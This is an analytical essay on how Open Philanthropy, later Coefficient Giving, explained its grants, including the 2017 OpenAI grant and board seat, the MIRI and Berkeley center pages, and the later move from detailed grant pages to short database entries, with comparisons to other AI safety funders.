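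The grant might also lend OpenAI credibility. In his post on the board seat, Hoffman argued that OpenAI must have been getting something besides the money in return, since $30 million was only 3 percent of the $1 billion its backers had pledged. He thought the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's public support for it as a safety project. A commenter replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, and that nobody had shown it needed the endorsement. Hoffman said he was thinking of people who would decide a year later where to put their resources and would take the grant as a sign that OpenAI was good for safety.

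Another commenter noted that having a pledge of $1 billion is different from having the money, and the figures in Fortune support this objection. A donor who supplies a fifth of the money is doing more than lending its name, so Hoffman's inference from the low price is weak. But he had also argued that if the money did matter, Open Philanthropy was substantially expanding an organization that he thought made AI more dangerous.

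Open Philanthropy knew that a grant could work as a signal, since it had considered this when setting the size of MIRI's first grant. On the OpenAI page, staff expected the amount to surprise readers but did not discuss what readers might conclude about OpenAI.

Staff also did not discuss how the partnership might end, including how long Karnofsky would keep the seat and who would choose a successor. Nor did they say what one director could do if the others disagreed. John Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* lists six directors from the tax filing for the end of 2017, including Musk, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman and Karnofsky. The failure to discuss an ending is probably the most serious omission, because the case for the grant depended on influence. If Open Philanthropy lost the seat, it would lose the grant's main benefit, and OpenAI would still have the money.

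### Whether the grant was wise

These omissions are faults in the page whether or not the grant was good. Most of the later argument has been about the grant itself rather than the page.

Karnofsky defended the OpenAI grant in a January 2023 podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, when Dwarkesh Patel asked about grants with harmful effects. Karnofsky agreed that faster AI progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also set important precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He called the question "highly debatable." He also distinguished the grant's effect from OpenAI's overall effect, since much of the point of the grant had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. This is roughly the discussion of acceleration that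 the grant page lacks, though it came nearly six years later and is much shorter than the reservations about MIRI.

Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, gave a different defense on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought it was effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant. With less money, he thought, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round and set up its for-profit company before 2019, or its original funders might have given more. He hoped the grant had slowed the acceleration of AI and was "quite skeptical" that it had added to it. His account is plausible, and he had looked back at messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, but it is still a guess about what other people would have done.

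One critic in the discussion compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn. If each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing an impressive model, thirty draws give a 26 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26). For a lab that can already pay for 105 draws, thirty more add only about 9 percentage points. These odds are invented, and the critic accepted that the effect shrinks when other money is plentiful. Moskovitz thought the analogy was bad anyway. He had been on the board of another AI lab, Vicarious, where raising money had depended on someone getting excited about the story and on smaller milestones.

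Moskovitz was vaguer about the benefits. He wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. But he was not sure what anyone could legally share in public, and he added that it is hard to show what any one director has changed. That is fair, but outsiders still cannot weigh the benefits against the possible harm.

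The dispute became harsher in 2024, after OpenAI's directors had fired Altman as chief executive and then failed to keep him out. Some critics wanted everyone involved in the grant to lose any say over AI safety. They argued that the failure showed how little influence the money had bought, and that the connection had encouraged people worried about AI to take jobs at OpenAI. Defenders answered that Open Philanthropy's staff had never meant to speed OpenAI up, and that a decision can end badly without having been an obvious mistake. One defender thought the people mattered much more than the money, and estimated that safety-minded employees at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, though most of them were not there because of the grant. If that is roughly right, Open Philanthropy's staff should have worried more about the endorsement than about the $30 million.

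### What became of the partnership

Staff planned to ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or what Open Philanthropy thought, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and how far the two agreed about AI risk. They planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years, in 2020. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published any of these reviews, so the public record of what the partnership changed is little more than the remarks of Karnofsky and Moskovitz, who both had reason to defend it. Open Philanthropy also does not appear to have renewed the grant. Because OpenAI could raise money from investors starting in 2019, the lack of a renewal is weak evidence of a negative verdict on OpenAI, though some readers took it as one.

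Open Philanthropy staff had thought OpenAI "fairly likely" to become extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, and it has remained a leading lab. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (May 2026) called it one of the world's most powerful and valuable AI companies, and Frances Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, gave its value as $852 billion. The accuracy of the forecast makes the missing discussion of harm matter more, since an important lab can do more damage as well as more good.

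In 2017 Open Philanthropy staff described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us," but that agreement did not last so well. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the effective altruism community, which Coefficient Giving funds, has sometimes clashed with OpenAI's vision for AI.

Karnofsky left the board in the fall of 2021. Loeber reports that he cited a potential conflict of interest, because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping her brother start the rival company Anthropic. Staff had disclosed the relationship in two sentences, and it ended Karnofsky's part in the arrangement on which the whole case for the grant rested. Nobody could have expected staff to predict Anthropic in 2017, but they could have asked what Karnofsky would do if his family's interests conflicted with OpenAI's.

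Open Philanthropy's claim to the seat was never clear. Loeber thought it looked permanent and inferred that Karnofsky had chosen his successor, while a commenter on the timeline wrote that the deal had covered only three years. The successor was Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment that September. Karnofsky had managed her at Open Philanthropy, according to Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. But having worked there did not make her the funder's representative, and nothing public shows that she answered to it.

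Toner was one of the four directors who fired Altman in November 2023. She later said that they had stopped believing what he told them (Fortune, 2024). When she resigned later that month, Toner (2023) wrote that the decision had been about the board's ability to supervise the company, not a wish to slow OpenAI's work. Open Philanthropy had hoped to provide supervision through its board seat. After she left, it had neither a director of its own nor a former employee on the board.

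Christiano, one of the advisors named in the 2017 disclosures, has since joined the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation said it chose him for his alignment research and his government work on testing AI models, and did not mention Open Philanthropy.

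## How the practice faded and grant pages ended (2016 to 2026)

In September 2016, the month MIRI announced its first grant, Open Philanthropy stopped writing in detail about every grant. Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that it would still write at length about many grants, especially those that showed how staff thought or that seemed interesting to discuss. Most others would get only a database entry with the date, amount and recipient. In rare cases staff would delay publishing even these facts, for example when a grant might reveal tactics on a contested issue.

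Karnofsky still wanted to share what Open Philanthropy learned so that others could build on it, but he no longer thought outsiders should be able to follow and criticize the reasoning behind every decision. He thought that goal suited GiveWell, which exists to recommend charities to the public and asks donors to trust its recommendations partly because it explains them fully. Staff also began to avoid the word "transparency," which he thought led people to expect too much.

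### Reasons for publishing less

The practice faded partly because the arguments for grants had become harder to explain. GiveWell looks for giving opportunities it can justify with public, verifiable information. Open Philanthropy had dropped this requirement to consider riskier grants, and in AI it relied heavily on technical advisors and long conversations with experts. Karnofsky had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about why AI risk was a good cause for philanthropy, and they still gave only a broad outline of the case. Since general readers never saw the full case, they seldom offered useful criticism of it.

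This explains why staff could not publish a complete case for each grant, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out their doubts, because listing the main doubts takes much less work than justifying a grant in full. In 2016, staff covered the risks of the Fed Up campaign in one paragraph, though they could refer readers to an earlier page.

Publishing also carried risks in contested areas. Political opponents could use details of a grantee's plans, and people who disliked the funder's goals might harass its staff. If readers misunderstood its thinking, the funder could become less attractive to job applicants, grantees and experts. Karnofsky gave the example of AI, where some people might see the funder as alarmist and hostile to technology, and others as overconfident and obsessed with technology. He thought staff had largely managed these risks so far, but only by spending a lot of time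 on their public writing.

A change in procedure probably mattered most for the reservations sections. Program officers, who run the grantmaking in a particular area, had been writing one document to recommend the grant to colleagues and explain it to the public. After the change, they wrote only for colleagues, and other staff produced a separate public page. This gave program officers more time for their main job, but the public pages took extra staff work and no longer served as the internal record.

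Karnofsky did not discuss how this might affect the published doubts. A program officer who wants colleagues to approve a grant has to address the doubts they are likely to raise. When the same document went on the website, those doubts were published unless someone chose to remove them, but after the split someone had to choose to add them. Open Philanthropy had also said in 2014 that writing for the public sharpened its staff's thinking, and the people who chose the grants now did less of it.

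Some public pages were still candid after the split. Someone other than the grant investigator wrote the 2016 MIRI page, for example, and it has some of the frankest reservations the funder ever published. But writing such a page was now an additional job, and in later years staff usually skipped it.

### Karnofsky's 2017 essay on public discourse

In 2007 Karnofsky wanted foundations to show their reasoning to as many people as possible, because anyone might notice a mistake. Karnofsky (2017) wrote in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* that, after nearly a decade of publishing, he could hardly think of a case in which a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new point and changed the funder's views. The valuable criticism came from a small number of people who knew the subject well, followed the funder's work closely and tended to be in private contact with its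 staff. He conceded that his view had also changed partly because he no longer needed public discussion as much as he had when he was an outsider, since he could now usually get information privately.

One commenter objected that Karnofsky had mostly weighed the pros and cons for Open Philanthropy itself. The commenter argued that the public had more to learn from the funder as it became more expert, even if the funder had less to learn from the public. Several others agreed, and one wrote that the funder's work had saved them months of research. But they mainly praised its reports on whole subjects and its notes from conversations with experts, so their comments are not much evidence for the value of grant pages.

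Other commenters thought Karnofsky was overlooking how people became insiders. Someone might read the public material, get interested and write to the staff privately, after which Karnofsky would no longer count them as part of the public. The published work would deserve some credit for their advice, they argued, even if nobody ever left a useful comment on a blog post. Karnofsky accepted that this had sometimes happened, but replied that staff only had to publish enough to interest such people, which was far less than a full account of every decision.

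Karnofsky also wrote that the material most likely to help others overlapped fairly little with the material that was riskiest to publish. This is plausible for general reports on a cause, but less so for doubts about a particular grantee, because other donors would want to know about them for the same reason the grantee would want them kept private.

### Two pages on the same center

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley, $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI, led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote one of the most widely used textbooks on AI. On a page with several numbered sections, staff argued that a well-funded center at a major university would help establish AI safety as an academic field and make it easier for researchers to enter. They listed Russell's other sources of funding and explained why they had not waited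 to hear whether he would win a much larger grant from the National Science Foundation.

The page has no reservations section, but staff recorded a forecast. They gave a 50 percent chance that in two years the center would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field, according to at least one of their relevant technical advisors. The grant came to about $1.1 million a year, so the center would probably need other donors to reach $2 million. This forecast meets Muehlhauser's standard better than most of the reservations sections do, because staff gave a probability for an outcome they could later check. But they did not say what they thought might go wrong, so readers could not tell whether they were more worried about the center's funding or its reputation.

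In 2021 Open Philanthropy more than doubled its support, to $11,955,246 over five years, and explained the grant in a few sentences. Staff wrote that the grant was a renewal and would let the center expand its research and student training. They did not report whether the forecast had come true, which would have been one of the most useful things to tell readers about a renewal. The 2019 MIRI page was also very short, but staff could refer readers to a detailed list of doubts from 2016, whereas no such list existed for the Berkeley center.

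### Grilo's count and the case for longer pages

By 2024 very short explanations were normal even for the largest grants. In *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy’s large grants ...*, Vasco Grilo (2024) counted the paragraphs on the page for the largest grant in each of 30 areas, as of February 17 that year. He left out headings and standard lines, such as the investigator's name or a link to earlier grants, and counted a bulleted list as one paragraph. The grants averaged $14.2 million in 2022 dollars, and their pages averaged 2.5 paragraphs. Twenty-three of the 30 pages had only one paragraph.

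An average of 2.5 means 75 paragraphs in total, so the other seven pages had 52, or more than seven each on average. Staff were still explaining a few large grants at some length. Grilo did not count reservations, and a single count cannot show when the pages became shorter. But a one-paragraph page that has to describe the grantee and the purpose of the money has hardly any room for doubts.

In the comments on Grilo's post, MathiasKB, who had seen some of the internal analyses and thought them pretty good, wished that Open Philanthropy would publish them all. But MathiasKB expected that if it did, someone would find errors that any expert could have corrected, and others would call the funder irresponsible and demand a response. Soon a new post would use the episode to argue that the leaders of the effective altruism movement were incompetent. MathiasKB thought removing the errors in advance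 might not be worth the effort, and so wanted readers to become more forgiving.

Another commenter, cata, thought this placed too little faith in readers. Cata took GiveWell much more seriously because it publishes detailed cost-effectiveness spreadsheets, even though critics pick at them. David T added that GiveWell had dropped entire programs after learning that its original reasons were too optimistic, and that people still generally thought well of it. Silence had not protected Open Philanthropy from criticism either, since people argued fiercely about its funding of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford used as a conference venue, before it had published even a paragraph on the grant.

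GiveWell's experience is good evidence that a funder can survive public correction. It does not show that Open Philanthropy would have gained as much from being corrected publicly, because GiveWell has to persuade strangers to donate, while Open Philanthropy mainly advised Moskovitz and Tuna, who could see whatever they needed to. Grilo, however, thought the fear of criticism made sense for organizations with uncertain funding, but not for one with a billionaire behind it.

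A third commenter, Jason, pointed out that a writeup could be much longer than one paragraph and still much shorter than a full internal analysis. Jason also expected an error in a five-paragraph summary to be more important than the average error in a 30-page report, since a short summary would contain the main facts and conclusions. For funders that make many small grants, Jason suggested better writeups for a random tenth of the grants, selected after the funding decisions were made. Readers could then judge the usual quality of the grants with much less work for staff.

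A random draw would fix a weakness in the 2016 policy, under which staff chose which grants to explain and could avoid the embarrassing ones. But if a funder made a few enormous grants, the draw could easily miss the most important one. Grilo wanted to give larger grants a higher chance of selection. Jason was wary of weighting the draw too heavily by size, because grantmakers would then know in advance which decisions the public was likely to examine.

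### The Helena grant and the published applications

In November 2022 Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to an organization called Helena for work on health security policy. The following year a critic, who disclosed having been turned down for a job at Open Philanthropy, found no sign that Helena had relevant experience and asked the funder to publish its investigation.

The grant investigator replied publicly that, before recommending the grant, they had made reference calls about Helena's claims and considered concerns similar to the critic's. The investigator thought the case was strong enough to justify a bet on a small chance of a large success, especially since the funder's standard for making grants was more permissive at the time. The investigator also denied any conflict of interest, saying they had dealt with Helena only through three phone calls and some emails.

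Some readers complained that this described the procedure without explaining what success would look like or why Helena might achieve it. Others answered that Open Philanthropy had never promised to justify every grant and was still more open than most foundations. One suggested that in rare cases a few independent people could read the confidential reasons and report only whether the grant was reasonable. About six months later, another commenter wrote that Helena's recent work had fully justified the money, but did not describe the work.

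The investigator had evidently thought about the doubts, so a short reservations section would have required little new thinking. Readers could have learned from it which concerns staff shared and why they made the grant anyway, unless those reasons were confidential.

Lewis Bollard, who led Open Philanthropy's work on farm animal welfare, has given practical reasons against longer grant pages. Staff would need time to write them and to agree on the wording with grantees. Grantees would share less confidential information if they expected it to be published, and readers might quote rough estimates out of context. He also thought few people would read the pages, and that most of those who did could not redirect much money.

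When a reader suggested publishing the grantees' applications instead, Bollard replied that Open Philanthropy used to do this by default, with the grantees' permission. Applicants had then written less freely or prepared a second version for the public. The meat industry had also used the *Guardian*'s published proposal for funding for its reporting on factory farming as evidence that the newspaper was biased.

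This is the most convincing evidence in the debate that openness can do harm, because Bollard was describing what happened with real applications. But farm animal welfare has well-organized opponents, and the harm came from publishing what the grantees had written. Staff could publish some of their own doubts without asking applicants to reveal anything new, though doing so might still offend the grantee.

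### From grant pages to databases

By July 2025, Open Philanthropy's standard process was for its communications team to draft a description of each grant and the reasons for it. The grant's investigator reviewed and approved the text, and could then send it to the grantee for comment. Open Philanthropy published almost all grants. The exceptions included cases where publicity might endanger a grantee, help political opponents or violate someone's privacy. In 2023 it had also stopped naming most individuals who received grants, and it removed some names from older pages.

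Individual grant pages ended at about this time. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, staff produced a page for most grants from 2012 through mid-2025, and each fund now has a database with the vast majority of its grants. A separate archive holds the old summaries. Coefficient Giving describes the old pages as having "a brief summary of the grantee's work," which is accurate for many of the later ones but omits the lengthy arguments and lists of reservations that some pages contained.

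Old links no longer reliably lead to these arguments. A copy on the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, shows that in March 2026 the address of the 2019 MIRI page led to Coefficient Giving's general page about its funds. Readers who want the long explanations may need archived copies, such as those of the MIRI and OpenAI pages from April 2024.

The newer entries are too short to say much about doubts. In September 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $28,675,000 over three years for FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. This was almost as much as OpenAI had received in 2017, when staff gave the size of the grant as a reason for explaining it. The FAR.AI entry, which Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* reproduces, has three sentences that describe the planned spending, the organization's purpose and the link to an earlier grant, and mention no risks.

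Coefficient Giving now tells grantees that it will normally publish basic information about what a grant is for and why it was made. Staff do not usually show grantees the text first, although grantees can ask to see it. In 2014, staff sometimes negotiated over drafts for weeks or months. They can probably skip that review now because the entries contain little that a grantee would object to.

### What staff still write for colleagues

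Staff still debate grants in writing. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes two stages at which an investigator may prepare an internal writeup. The first writeup is short and helps senior colleagues say how interested they are and settle which key questions to investigate. After an investigation that typically takes one to three months, the investigator submits a more detailed case to a manager and senior leaders, who discuss it and decide. More than 99.5 percent of grants that pass this step were eventually funded, so it is effectively the last point at which a doubt is likely to stop a grant.

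Investigators also ask potential grantees what difficulties they expect, and later check-ins cover open questions from the approval discussion, so staff must keep track of at least some uncertainties. Coefficient Giving does not say whether the writeups have a section on reservations, and the format may vary between funds. Some grants skip the standard approval because certain senior staff can recommend "discretionary" grants from a small pool of money.

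### Other funders

Funders of AI safety work differ widely in how much they explain their grants. Manifund gives experts called regrantors a budget to distribute, and its *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million, along with the reasoning behind them. Applicants post their proposals publicly, which Austin, who works at Manifund, considered a low-effort way to share about 70 percent of what the grantmaker knows. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* is more private. It supported 18 organizations in its first nine months, and Longview offers its report on these grants to potential donors looking to give more than $100,000.

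The Long-Term Future Fund, a part of EA Funds that made many small grants, moved from explanations to a database much as Open Philanthropy did. Its managers used to publish payout reports explaining why they made grants. EA Funds staff thought these reports were excellent but slow to produce, and wanted the managers to spend their time evaluating applications. The database gives most grants a single sentence. Linch, who worked at EA Funds, said in the discussion of Grilo's count that the managers had written pretty detailed reasoning when they made only 27 grants in a round. By 2024 they were making about 200 a year, and EA Funds had two full-time employees. Open Philanthropy had about 120, so a shortage of staff is a weaker excuse for it, although it also had far more money to grant.

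The fund's managers decided to close it in August 2026. Lundin (2026) announced a successor in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The new fund will publish quarterly reports, the first due before the end of the year, that include "representative write-ups" of what it supported and why. If its staff pick the examples, readers won't be able to tell whether they left out the grants they doubted most.
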